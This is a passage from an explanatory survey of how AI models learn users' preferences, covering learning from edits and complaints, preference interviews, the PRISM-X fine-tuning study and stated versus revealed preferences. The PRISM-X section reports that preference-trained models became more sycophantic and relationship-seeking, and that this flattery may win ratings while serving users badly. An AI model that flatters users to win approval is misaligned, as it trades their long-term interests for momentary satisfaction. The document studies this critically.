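distance(edited texts, ideal) ≤ (1 − γ) · distance(drafts, ideal)

"Distance" here is the difference between two probability distributions over texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. If drafts are 0.8 from the ideal and γ is 0.5, the edited texts are at most 0.4 away. If γ is 0.05, they are at most 0.76 away, so a model that imitates the edits may hardly improve. A preference pair requires less of the editor, since the edited version only has to be better than the draft.

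Misra and colleagues tested this on tasks adapted from PRELUDE, with simulated users who applied either all or only some of their preferences in each edit. The final test always used thorough editors. For summaries, the edit distance divided by the draft's length was about 0.95 without training. Imitation reduced it to 0.54 when the training edits were thorough, but only to 0.93 when they were partial. DPO did better with partial edits (0.83) but raised it to 1.08 with thorough ones. Training on both objectives together gave 0.21 and 0.36. For emails, however, DPO alone did better than the combination when the training edits were partial, and about equally well when they were thorough.

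These models learned from 10,000 or 20,000 edits, far more than one person is likely to make to an assistant's responses, so the method suits a group with shared preferences better than an individual. But the distinction between thorough and partial edits also applies to written summaries. If Irena removes the pleasantries from a response and leaves a long explanation, her summary shouldn't list long explanations as something she likes.

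### Taste or error

Even a thorough edit doesn't show why the user made it. If Irena changes the delivery day from Monday to Tuesday, she is correcting a fact, and a summary that says she prefers Tuesdays would be wrong. If she deletes a sentence about a discount, the reason is less clear. She may find the sentence too pushy, or the discount may have ended.

*DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps organize events by email, tries to separate the two. It first prompts the model to decide whether an edit to an email concerns format or style. If the edit concerns content, such as a date, the model records nothing. Otherwise it notes the change and the occasion, for example that the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks" when first writing to a particular person. This should filter out the delivery day, but the model would still have to guess about the discount.

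Users also correct assistants by complaining in their next message. *PersonaForge* (2026) analysed sessions in which people worked with AI agents, which can run commands and use other tools. It searched for words typical of corrections and found them in 38.7% of sessions with more than one user message. Of the corrections in the five categories it reports, about 58% concerned lost context, 17% a wrong approach, 16% format, 6% an ignored instruction and 3% invented information. Complaints about format are the most likely to reflect taste, though complaints about a wrong approach may sometimes reflect it too. A summarizer that turned every complaint into a preference would therefore fill the summary mostly with records of the agent's mistakes. The proportions may differ in ordinary chat or writing, which involve less technical work that can go wrong.

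A system that trains the model's weights can use a complaint without deciding what kind it is. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the probability of each token in the assistant's answer with and without the user's follow-up message o in view:

signal for token i = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

In the paper's example, a user asks for YES or NO on whether water is wet, receives "YES, water is wet", and replies, "I said YES or NO only." If the model gives the comma after YES a probability of 0.6 without the reply and 0.05 with it, the signal for the comma is −2.48, which discourages the model from continuing past YES. The signal for YES itself may stay close to zero. These signals show which part of the answer to change, but not whether the user wants one-word answers in later conversations. That question has to be settled before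 a written summary can include a line about one-word answers.

A complaint in words is easier to interpret than an unexplained edit, but models may be worse at acting on it. In reasoning tasks, *In-Place Feedback* (2025) found that models took up corrections more reliably when users edited the answer than when they gave feedback in a later message. The study concerns repairs within one conversation, not lasting preferences. Complaints from everyday use are also inconsistent, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes them in its full title as "noisy as a learning signal". The best evidence for a preference summary may be an edit with a short reason, if users are willing to give one.

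### One occasion or a lasting preference

Gröner and Chiou give an example of how much a model can infer from one edit. A participant writing for children's television shortened a summary of Google's research tool NotebookLM and removed details such as release dates. From this edit the model listed eleven preferences, including a factual tone, consistent present tense and a lack of imagery, though the original had no imagery to remove. The model had been prompted for preferences based on changes the user had made "or not made", so it treated features the participant left alone as deliberate choices. The instructions for the audience were to write something exciting and fun, but following this list would have produced the opposite.

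Repetition helps to identify lasting preferences. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that stores fragments of users' past prompts and suggests them again. It records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or rewrites each one. When a user repeatedly rewrites a certain kind of preference, the system gives the new version priority in similar situations. It lowers a fragment's priority in situations where the user often rejects it. One unusual letter would therefore have little effect. But people may also repeat a correction because the assistant keeps making the same mistake, or because it is the easiest way to finish a task. Someone who always cuts text may want shorter answers or may find cutting easier than rewriting. A written request for shorter answers is clearer evidence, and it can be checked against the person's later ratings.

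A system must also apply each preference in the right situations. If Irena removes pleasantries from letters to suppliers, the preference may apply to all business letters, or only to letters to people she has known for years. CIPHER decides by measuring how similar the texts are, but in the email test this was no better than chance at finding the right kind of message.

### Users who don't edit

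A user may leave a draft unedited because it is good, because they didn't bother to change it, or because they edited it in another program, where the assistant can't observe the changes. In every case, CIPHER stores the preference it used as though it had worked. If Irena is too busy one morning to remove a stiff opening, CIPHER becomes a little more likely to reuse the preference that led to it.

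Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 participants, a quarter of those who finished, for leaving the first summary unchanged. That summary had not yet been adapted to anyone, so users could commonly leave drafts unedited even when they aren't personalized. When Gröner and Chiou included these participants in the analysis, the correlation between participants' ratings and the similarity of draft and final text rose from 0.37 to 0.49. Participants may therefore have thought somewhat better of the drafts they left unedited, though careless participants could also have given high ratings without much thought. A system could treat an unedited draft as weak evidence that the user liked it and give more weight to an edit, or occasionally ask the user whether the draft was right.

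## Experiments with real people: questions, prompts and fine-tuning

An assistant that can't tell why a user left a draft unchanged could ask. A simulated user answers from its written persona, so only experiments with real people can show whether their answers predict their later choices and whether they mind being asked. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model interviews the user and then predicts the user's decisions from the transcript.

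### Interviews, written prompts and labelled examples

GATE combines features of two older methods. Users can label examples, which is easy but limits them to the examples on offer. Or they can write a prompt, which may contain anything they think of but gives them no help in thinking of it. In an interview they can answer freely, and each question can build on earlier answers. Li and colleagues describe the aim of all these methods as keeping this sum low, averaged over users:

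α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is what the user supplied, C(s) is the time and effort it took, and A is how far the model's predictions f̂ differ from the user's own decisions f. The constants α and β set how much effort a gain in accuracy is worth. The experiment gave everyone up to five minutes, compared the predictions, and measured effort separately through participants' own reports.

GPT-4 interviewed users in one of three ways: it invented examples for them to judge, such as an article on fusion cuisine; asked yes-or-no questions; or asked open-ended questions, such as which hobbies they have and why. Each of the 388 participants was given one of three topics: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Some wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed.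 For the article topic, two further groups labelled real news articles. Each group had 19 to 31 people.

Afterwards, everyone judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript or paragraph to estimate the probability that they would say "yes" to each one. Suppose it estimates the chance that Irena wants to read about bread ovens at 0.5 before the interview and 0.8 after it. The interview gains 0.3 if she says yes and loses 0.3 if she says no. The main score averages these gains and losses minute by minute, so it rewards questions that reveal something useful early.

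Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written prompts in all three tasks, although the difference in the bread task could be due to chance. Across the three kinds of question, interviews did better than prompts in 6 of 10 comparisons on final predictions and in 7 of 10 on the score that rewards speed. (The paper counts ten comparisons, though three kinds of question in three tasks make nine.) In the article task, interviews also did significantly better than labelled examples, and open-ended questions did best. Participants found interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt, and often less demanding.

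Written prompts did worse partly because people overestimated how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who wrote about their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. In the bread task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Custom instructions on a settings page resemble these written prompts, so they probably have similar gaps.

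Interview answers are also stated preferences, so none of this counts against stated preferences in general. The test cases relied on statements too, since participants said which articles they would like to read but didn't read them. While judging the cases, they could also look back at what they had said earlier. Li and colleagues told them to go by intuition if it conflicted with their earlier statements, but couldn't check that they did. The results show that a good question can draw out a preference people would have left out, but they are weaker evidence of what those people would do with real articles.

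### What later studies of questioning found

OPEN gets better questions by calculating how much each should reveal. *STaR-GATE* (2024) instead trains the model that asks the questions. It starts from 25,500 combinations of an invented persona and a task. A model with access to the persona writes an ideal answer, and training rewards questions whose replies make that answer more likely. After two rounds, the trained model's answers won 72% of comparisons with the original model's, though the users were simulated.

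In studies of interviews about software requirements, the researchers know in advance what there is to find, so the results give a rough idea of how much an untrained interviewer misses. In *LLMREI* (2025), the interviewer using the better of two prompts fully elicited up to 61% of the requirements and partly elicited another 13%. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) compared GPT-4o's follow-up questions with human ones. GPT-4o's questions were about as clear, relevant and informative as the human ones when it had minimal guidance, and better when its prompt described common interviewer mistakes. A personal assistant may do worse than these figures suggest, because people commissioning software have usually thought about what it should do, but few people have thought about how they like things explained.

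Asking users questions can improve generated text as well as predictions. In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2024), participants requested a document and answered three questions about it. The system then wrote one version with their answers and one without, and participants compared the two. They could probably recognize the version that used their answers because they had just typed them, and this may have raised its ratings.

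In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether being asked about their preferences affects how people judge the recommendations that follow. Their 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a group dinner. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each participant received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, such as a one-week deadline for installing the lock. All three still respected any preferences the participant had just given.

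Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were most likely to miss an error in the part of the decision that a question had covered. If someone asks Irena whether she would rather install the lock herself and the recommendation reflects her reply, she may not notice that the installer comes too late. Satisfaction after an interview is therefore weak evidence that the interviewer got everything right. A user's approval of a preference summary written after an interview may also be weak evidence, since the user could approve it without reading it closely.

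The wording of a question can also change the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question people answered when comparing two courses of action. One wording directed attention to the reward collected along the way, the other to how far the decisions fell short of the best possible ones. The resulting answers were better training data for a model that assumed the matching kind of preference. An interviewer that asks Irena whether an explanation is accurate may therefore learn something different from one that asks whether it is helpful. Li and colleagues, however, found no sign that interviews shifted people's preferences, since interviewed participants judged the test cases much as the others did.

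People also differ in how they like to be questioned. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), responses to questioning varied more between users than between tasks. A follow-up study tried to learn these differences over three days and showed participants the resulting profile, but only three people took part.

### PRISM and the people who came back

The interviews above all gathered preferences for an immediate task. PRISM-X, by Kirk and colleagues, instead used preferences collected earlier and tested personalization with the same people who had provided them. The earlier data came from PRISM, a dataset collected in 2023 from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants described themselves and their values, and wrote two to five sentences on how an AI model should behave. They then talked to 21 language models. For each opening message, they rated up to four responses on a slider from "Terrible"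 to "Perfect" and continued with the model they had rated highest, rating two more responses at every turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings. The models were instructed to keep responses under 50 words so that length would not dominate the ratings.

About two years later, 530 of these people returned. They came from 52 countries by birth and lived in 32, although more than 40% were from the United Kingdom or the United States. Each of them compared four models:

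- The base model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, as its developer Meta released it.
- The pooled model was the same model after DPO on all PRISM participants' preferences.
- The model with user embeddings was the same model after P-DPO, which also learned an embedding for each participant.
- The prompted model was an untrained Llama with information about the participant in its system prompt.

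P-DPO doesn't learn each embedding from scratch. It builds the embedding eᵢ of user i from a set of components V that all users share, and learns only how much of each component the user needs:

eᵢ = V · wᵢ

This lets a person with few ratings benefit from what the model has learned about others. For each preference pair, training then lowers a mixture of two DPO losses, one with the user's own embedding and one with the generic embedding e₀:

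loss = α · ℓ(eᵢ) + (1 − α) · ℓ(e₀)

With α = 0, the model would learn only what users have in common, while α = 1 would train it only on responses tied to particular users, leaving it no basis for responding to a new user.

Each participant used one of four versions of the prompted model, assigned at random. The versions differed in the size of the Llama model, which had either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and in the prompt. The prompt contained either demographic details alone or those details plus a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the participant's written preferences, conversations and ratings.

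Participants did not know which model was which. They wrote an opening message, saw all four responses and picked the best one. Then they talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each from 0 to 100. They did this four times: on any subject, their values, a controversial issue, and their emotional wellbeing, a topic PRISM had not covered.

Participants also bid up to $10 for a weekly subscription to each model. Their bid affected whether they would buy the subscription but not the price, so it was best to bid what the subscription was worth to them. They learned afterwards that the researchers had no subscriptions to sell.

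### Fine-tuning beat prompting

After the opening message, participants chose the model with user embeddings 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the base model 22.0% and the prompted model 17.7%. The table shows each model's odds ratio relative to the base model, with 95% intervals in brackets. An odds ratio of 1.5 means people picked the model about one and a half times as often as the base model.

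| Measure | Prompted model | Pooled model | User embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best first response (odds ratio) | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92) | 1.31 (1.16 to 1.48) | 1.46 (1.30 to 1.65) |
| Ranked first after the conversation (odds ratio) | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.93) | 1.60 (1.42 to 1.82) | 1.70 (1.51 to 1.92) |
| Rating (points out of 100) | −3.6 (−4.9 to −2.3) | +4.3 (3.0 to 5.7) | +5.8 (4.5 to 7.1) |
| Weekly subscription | −$0.22 (−0.31 to −0.13) | +$0.33 (0.24 to 0.42) | +$0.43 (0.34 to 0.52) |

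On every measure, both fine-tuned models did better than the base model and the prompted model did worse. The order was the same in all four kinds of conversation. At first glance, telling a model about the user seems to have made its answers worse.

The prompted model looks less bad when its four versions are compared. Participants rated the 70-billion-parameter versions 6.0 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter ones (3.2 to 8.8). If half the participants used each size, the small prompted model scored only about half a point below the base model, which also had 8 billion parameters, and the large one scored about 6.6 points below it. So most of the penalty came from using the larger Llama, for reasons that are unclear. At equal size, adding information about the user made little difference.

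The GPT-4o profile didn't clearly help either. Prompts with demographics alone were rated 0.9 points lower than prompts that included the profile, but the interval ran from 3.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher. Kirk and colleagues also give average ratings of 59 for the summary prompt and 52 for the demographic one, but these are close to the estimates for the small model with summaries and the large model with demographics, so the gap probably reflects model size more than prompt content.

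### How much of the gain was personal

The pooled model accounts for 4.3 of the 5.8 points of improvement in ratings, or about three-quarters. Adding user embeddings gained another 1.5 points, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.8 based on the published standard error. The extra $0.10 a week and the extra first choices were borderline statistically significant, and the difference in first-place rankings was far from significant. Judging by the full rankings, a participant would prefer the model with user embeddings to the pooled one 51% of the time (49% to 53%).

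Most participants benefited from what others had liked, although Kirk and colleagues had thought that pooling people's contradictory preferences might produce a model that suited nobody.

Even the last 1.5 points are hard to attribute to tailoring the model to the individual, because the two fine-tuned models came from separate training runs with different objectives, and any two runs differ somewhat. A cleaner test would use the P-DPO model twice, once with the participant's own embedding and once with the generic one or a stranger's. The ratings behind the embeddings were also two years old and covered responses of under 50 words from 2023 models, so more recent data might have produced a larger gain.

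### Length, flattery and warmth

Length explains part of the ranking. First responses averaged 262 characters from the prompted model, 306 from the base model and 355 from the fine-tuned ones, and each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, length alone would give the prompted model an odds ratio of about 0.82, close to the 0.80 in the table. It would give the fine-tuned models about 1.25, which accounts for most of the pooled model's 1.31.

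When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for response length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant, and the pooled model's advantage shrank sharply. The model with user embeddings kept a significant lead over the base model, which the researchers take as a sign that individual personalization has benefits beyond longer responses. But that lead also includes what the model learned from other users, so only its length-adjusted lead over the pooled model could support the claim.

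GPT-5.4 then scored the responses on four traits from 1 to 10. Fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend with feelings and experiences of its own) and 0.46 higher on specificity. They scored slightly lower on taking a clear position. Even among responses of equal length, each extra point of specificity was associated with a participant rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

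Multiplying the changes by these effects suggests that greater specificity raised the fine-tuned models' ratings by about 2.2 points, and sycophancy and relationship-seeking together by about 1.8. This assumes the traits caused the ratings, which a correlation can't establish. Still, a sizeable part of the improvement may come from behaviour that pleases people briefly but serves them badly over months. Kirk and colleagues cite other research in which sycophantic AI made people less inclined to help others, but their own experiment lasted under an hour and did not measure later effects.

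A summarizer trained on choices could learn the same tastes. If Irena tends to choose the explanation that praises her question, the summarizer will be rewarded for writing "responds well to encouragement", because that line predicts her choices. She could at least delete the line from a written summary. But a model can flatter users without such a line, as the pooled model learned to do without any information about individual users.

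### Why this was not a test of statements against behaviour

Both sides of the comparison in PRISM-X used behavioural signals. GPT-4o wrote the profiles from participants' ratings and choices as well as their statements, and the prompts added age, gender and employment. The two sides differed in how the system stored the signals, whether anyone had trained the generator to use them, and whether it had also learned from the other participants. The written profiles lost, but this doesn't by itself show that recorded choices work better than written preferences.

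GPT-4o wrote the profiles from an instruction, without the training that POPI and PLUS give their summarizers. The profiles were also long, and the prompt with a profile averaged 581 tokens. In POPI's simulated tests, untrained summaries of about that length also did little for a small Llama model, while trained ones helped. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't optimize the prompts and that prompting probably works better with the strongest models. They still suggest that embeddings capture preferences that "cannot be articulated in natural language". The experiment can't show this, because a better summarizer might have put the same preferences into words.

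The design does not include the pooled model with a preference summary in its prompt, which is the combination a developer would most want to know about. This combination would benefit from everyone's ratings, and comparing it with the pooled model alone would show what the summary adds. To separate the effect of people's statements from that of their behaviour, the experiment would also need two summaries of similar length for each person, one from what they had written and one from what they had chosen, both given to the same generator.

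The comparison does show that, for a small open model, training on a varied group's preferences improved answers more than adding an untrained profile to the prompt. Knowing the individual added little further improvement.

### Real participants and their simulated doubles

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. For each person, the prompt contained their demographics, written preferences and description of their values. In separate versions, GPT-4o ranked the four models after either reading the person's actual conversations or holding its own. The table gives the share of trials in which it picked the participant's favourite, and the approximate share of model pairs it put in the same order as the participant did. The last row compares participants' rankings with their own ratings of the same conversations.

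| Ranking compared with the participant's | Same favourite | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 50% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| Simulated user, participant's conversations | 40% | 61% |
| Participant's own ratings | 69% | 79% |

The simulation matched the human results much better when scores were averaged over everyone. Its overall scores for the four models correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or 0.99, but a correlation over four points can easily be that high when two models are clearly better than the others. The version given real conversations scored the pooled model above the one with user embeddings, whereas people had scored the user-embedding model slightly higher. That small difference mattered most for personalization. GATE's simulations had a similar limit. GPT-4 with a persona matched the human pattern for articles and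 email addresses but not for the ethics of stealing bread.

The simulated users also had habits that real people lack. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the model listed first as best 45% of the time and the one listed last only 7%, though the order was random. Real people's favourites were spread almost evenly across the four positions. Simulated users preferred timeless topics such as remote work, while people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. The simulated users also wrote polished paragraphs and agreed with nearly everything, and the models responded with more specific and more opinionated answers than they gave people.

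The simulated users also tended to repeat their profiles, often word for word. On a scale from 1 to 10, they averaged 3.6 for this habit, compared with 1.4 for people. This matters for tests of preference summaries because the summarizer has less to infer when a simulated user recites its hidden preferences. GPT-4o is now an old model, and researchers have since trained simulators specifically to behave like people, so newer ones may do better. Comparing them with a person's own consistency is still a good test.

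### What people wrote in 2023 and how they wanted to be asked

At the end of the experiment, participants saw the sentences they had written in 2023 about how an AI model should behave. Of the 530 participants, 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that the text still represented their preferences, even though the share using language models daily had risen from 5% in 2023 to 32% when they returned. When invited to update the text, 47% made some change, usually a small one. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for guidance tailored to the user, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants.

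A preference summary based on such statements may therefore stay acceptable for a long time. But it is easier for people to agree with their earlier text than to produce it again, and the 92% figure would probably have been lower if participants had written a new statement for comparison. Agreement also doesn't show that the text is complete. The people in GATE's experiment also thought their paragraphs covered their preferences until they saw the test cases. Some edits added what short statements tend to leave out, such as exceptions to a rule or different behaviour for research and creative writing.

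Kirk and colleagues finally asked participants how acceptable they found six sources of information for personalization, judged by usefulness, comfort and control. On a scale from 0 to 100, written instructions averaged about 76, ratings of responses 73, full chat history 64, demographics 61, psychological characteristics 50, and facial expressions or eye movements recorded by a camera 36. Participants preferred supplying information deliberately to having a system infer it, by 74 to 53 on average. They had just spent most of an hour rating responses, and they made little distinction between doing that and stating a preference.

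Chat history, the source that a summarizer in a deployed assistant is most likely to use, scored 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control. A summary that users can read and edit might raise the control score, but the survey described only the sources, not what a system would do with them. Users' acceptance of written instructions also doesn't show that the instructions are accurate. PRISM can be used to test accuracy separately, because its participants rated how important various qualities of an answer were before they chose between actual answers.

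## What recorded ratings show about self-reported preferences

PRISM's participants used sliders to rate how much they valued each of several qualities in an answer, such as being factual, creative or safe. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues (a different team from POPI's) compared these stated priorities with the ratings the same people later gave to real answers. Psychology research gives several reasons to expect a poor match.

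### Why people may misdescribe what they like

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passersby were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

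People also name causes that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who read the description said it increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgment are mostly picking a plausible cause, and are right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If so, users could correctly say they disliked an answer because it was a refusal, but might say they preferred an answer for its accuracy when they actually preferred it for its length.

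These studies don't show how often people are wrong in everyday life, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected mistakes. A reply, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that demand characteristics (cues about what an experimenter expects) could explain their data. Nisbett and Wilson's claim is also only about causes. For example, a shopper who can't say why she chose one pair of stockings still knows she wanted stockings.

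Users may also have no settled preference to report. Chen and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) for the view that people often construct preferences when asked about them. Irena may never have considered whether an assistant should present several viewpoints, but she will still choose a number when given a slider.

The words themselves can also be too abstract. "Factual" and "creative" describe a reader's impression, and no simple count of words or numbers in a text corresponds to them. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If Irena can't tell what drives her choices, the system should learn from the choices. If she forms a preference only when asked, the system should ask while she is doing the task. If the words are too abstract, it should ask about something visible on the page, such as length.

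### What the ratings rewarded

Chen and colleagues analysed ratings from 1 to 100 that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses. The responses answered the opening messages of 7,978 conversations, with up to four responses per message. Comparing only responses to the same message accounts for some people rating everything generously and some requests being easier to answer well. Even then, the highest- and lowest-rated responses in a typical conversation were 52 points apart.

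The researchers computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven were text proxies, meant to match the attributes on the sliders. For "factual and informative", for example, the proxy counts numbers and capitalized words such as names. The other five, including length, lists and refusals, were features the survey hadn't asked about. The analysis then fits this formula:

rating = level of the conversation + Σ βₖ · xₖ + model effect + position effect + error

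Here xₖ is how far an answer differs from the others in the same conversation on feature k, in standard deviations, and βₖ is the difference in rating points associated with one standard deviation. The model effect accounts for some models being better in general, and the position effect accounts for the order of the answers on the screen.

Length had the largest weight, 5.56 points. If two explanations differ only in length, and one is a standard deviation longer, the formula predicts that Irena will rate the longer one 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the prompt had a weight of 3.69, lists and headings 1.93, and phrases typical of refusals −2.14. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05).

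These are associations, and a longer answer may be rated higher because of its content rather than its length. PRISM's 50-word limit also kept the answers short, with a median of 57 words. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people would prefer 600 words to 300.

### Stated priorities and the features meant to match them

Participants rated almost every quality as important. Helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100 and factuality 89, and the only quality that averaged below 60 was reflecting the user's own values. To find out what mattered most to each person, Chen and colleagues subtracted the person's average from each rating and divided the result by the person's standard deviation. For someone whose ratings average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, a factuality rating of 95 gives a relative priority S of 1.5.

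They then let the weight of each feature depend on the person's priority for the matching attribute:

weight of feature k for person i = βₖ + γₖ · Sᵢₖ

If people reward what they say matters to them, γ should be positive. Its average over the seven attributes was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even if γ were 0.09, a relative priority of 1.5 would add only 0.14 points to a weight. Helpfulness was a partial exception. People who rated it as more important did reward relevance more, but whether this result remains significant after correction for multiple tests depends on how importance is scored.

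This could mean that people don't know what they reward, but the text proxies may also be bad measures. Counting numbers and names, for example, gives an answer full of wrong dates the same score as one with the right dates. After each conversation, participants rated their chosen answer on qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and safety. The count of numbers and names was almost unrelated to the factuality ratings (a standardized association of 0.01), while length had a somewhat stronger association (0.09). Cautionary phrases were no better at predicting how safe an answer seemed.

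Chen and colleagues therefore measured the attributes in two other ways. One is a composite of all twelve features, weighted by how well they predict readers' impressions. The other is a profile of the model that wrote the answer. To build the profiles, they split the participants at random and used one half's impressions to score each of the 21 models on each attribute. They then tested whether people in the other half who prioritized an attribute, for example factuality, gave higher ratings to models that scored high on it. The participants never saw these scores.

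The table shows the average γ from analyzing each measure separately and from analyzing all three together. Standard errors for the joint analysis are in brackets. The table's formula also includes the composites and profiles themselves, so its 0.08 for text proxies need not equal the 0.09 above.

| Measure | Example for "factual and informative" | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Numbers and names per 100 words | 0.08 | 0.00 (0.09) |
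| Composite | Twelve features, weighted to predict how factual an answer seems | 0.42 | 0.33 (0.14) |
| Model profile | How factual other people found this model's answers | 0.93 | 0.85 (0.23) |

People who say they care about factuality favour models that others find factual. This reflects more than a liking for good models in general, because the average γ was −0.06 when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute. However, a model that scores high on one attribute tends to score high on all of them, with an average correlation of 0.92, so the result rests on small differences between 21 models.

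The link was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and clear writing (1.43), and indistinguishable from zero for creativity and for reflecting the user's values. The result for values makes sense, since a model that reflects other people's values may not reflect Irena's.

In a preference summary, "wants factual answers" therefore gives a generator some guidance, but not much. The effect is less than one rating point per standard deviation of priority, in conversations where answers' ratings differed by 52 points. The profiles also describe whole models, so they don't show what a generator should change in a particular answer. A generator may have learned from its training data what readers find factual, but the analysis didn't test that.

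### Requests about length

Participants could also write comments after each conversation, which were typically about 25 words long. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests, such as a wish for a more concise answer or a complaint that an answer was too vague. They found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% asked for longer answers at least once.

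These requests did predict how people rated length. The researchers scored each participant as the share of their other conversations with a request for shorter answers minus the share with a request for longer ones. Suppose Irena had five other conversations and asked for shorter answers in one and longer answers in none. Her score is 0.2, and the estimated coefficient of −6.16 lowers her weight on length by 1.2 points, from about 5.6 to about 4.3. The association was weaker but still clear when the score used only conversations before the rated one (−3.50, standard error 1.05). The sliders' relative priorities added no detectable information about length.

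Irena would still give longer answers higher ratings. On these estimates, extra length would stop raising someone's ratings only if they asked for shorter answers in about nine out of ten conversations. That extrapolates far beyond what most participants did, but it suggests that one complaint isn't enough to conclude that someone "prefers short answers". "Wants shorter answers than most people" would fit the evidence better.

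The search rules were crude. A human coder who checked a sample agreed that about three quarters of what the rules had found were requests, and the check suggests that the rules missed around four in five requests. A language model would probably recognize more of the indirect requests. Requests also had no detectable relation to how the participant rated length in the same conversation, which is hard to explain. Perhaps people were commenting on the later part of the conversation, while the analysis covered only the first answers.

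People's explanations of individual choices revealed less about length. Participants rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. These ratings were closely related to how well they thought the answer did on that attribute (a standardized association of 0.55), but only weakly to its measured features (0.045 or less). Someone who says they chose an answer because it was informative probably found it informative without realizing that its length may have given that impression. However, participants rated their reasons and impressions together, after the conversation, so some of the agreement may come from wanting to be consistent.

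### Predicting the next choice

Chen and colleagues then tested whether any of this information helps predict which of two answers a person will rate higher. They studied 1,309 people with at least four conversations each, holding out one conversation at a time. Their pooled baseline used the features of the answers, the identity of the models and the order on the screen, but nothing about the individual. It correctly predicted the higher-rated answer in 65.8% of pairs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they added information about the person.

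| Added information | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Liking for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Similarity to the person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Slider ratings, applied to model profiles | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| The person's own feature weights | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Reasons for other choices | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
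| Slider ratings, applied to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A better pooled model, nothing personal | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 points means one more correct pair in about 770. Of the personal information tested, only the comments produced a gain whose interval lies above zero. The intervals don't allow for the twelve comparisons the researchers made, so even that gain may be due to chance. Replacing the linear pooled model with a more flexible one helped more than eight times as much. Some of the 3-point lead that PLUS had over a pooled reward model on PRISM might therefore disappear against a stronger pooled model, since the one it was compared with predicted only 59.8% of choices. However, the two studies used different test pairs.

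The ratings did no better than the statements, although they record the behaviour that the test measures. The main reason is lack of data. The average participant rated 21 first answers, from which the researchers had to estimate twelve weights. When they estimated the weights separately from two halves of a person's conversations, the two sets of weights correlated at only 0.02.

People may still differ in lasting ways. In a statistical model of the whole group, the average weight on length is 0.23 and the standard deviation between people is 0.17, both in standard deviations of a person's ratings. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. A simulation with differences of this size produced correlations between halves of no more than 0.044, so the observed 0.02 is expected with so few ratings. However, a method with fewer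 assumptions couldn't confirm that people differ in how they weight length.

A longer record would make the estimates more reliable. A person would need about 60 such conversations before their estimated weight for length was half signal and half noise, based on the simulated figure and the standard formula for how reliability grows with more data. A regular user of an assistant could have that many conversations quickly, but would rarely rate four alternative answers each time.

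A written summary might achieve more than these small gains, because no language model read what the participants had written. Chen and colleagues measured only how similar the written wishes were in meaning to each answer. This can't capture a wish for concise answers without jargon, since a concise answer about tax doesn't discuss concision. Their study is also a working paper based on a single dataset of crowdworkers and models from 2023. They wrote their plan before testing the outcomes, but they added the comparison of the three measures and the analysis of comments later, and they describe both as exploratory.

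### Sixty readers and a hundred choices each

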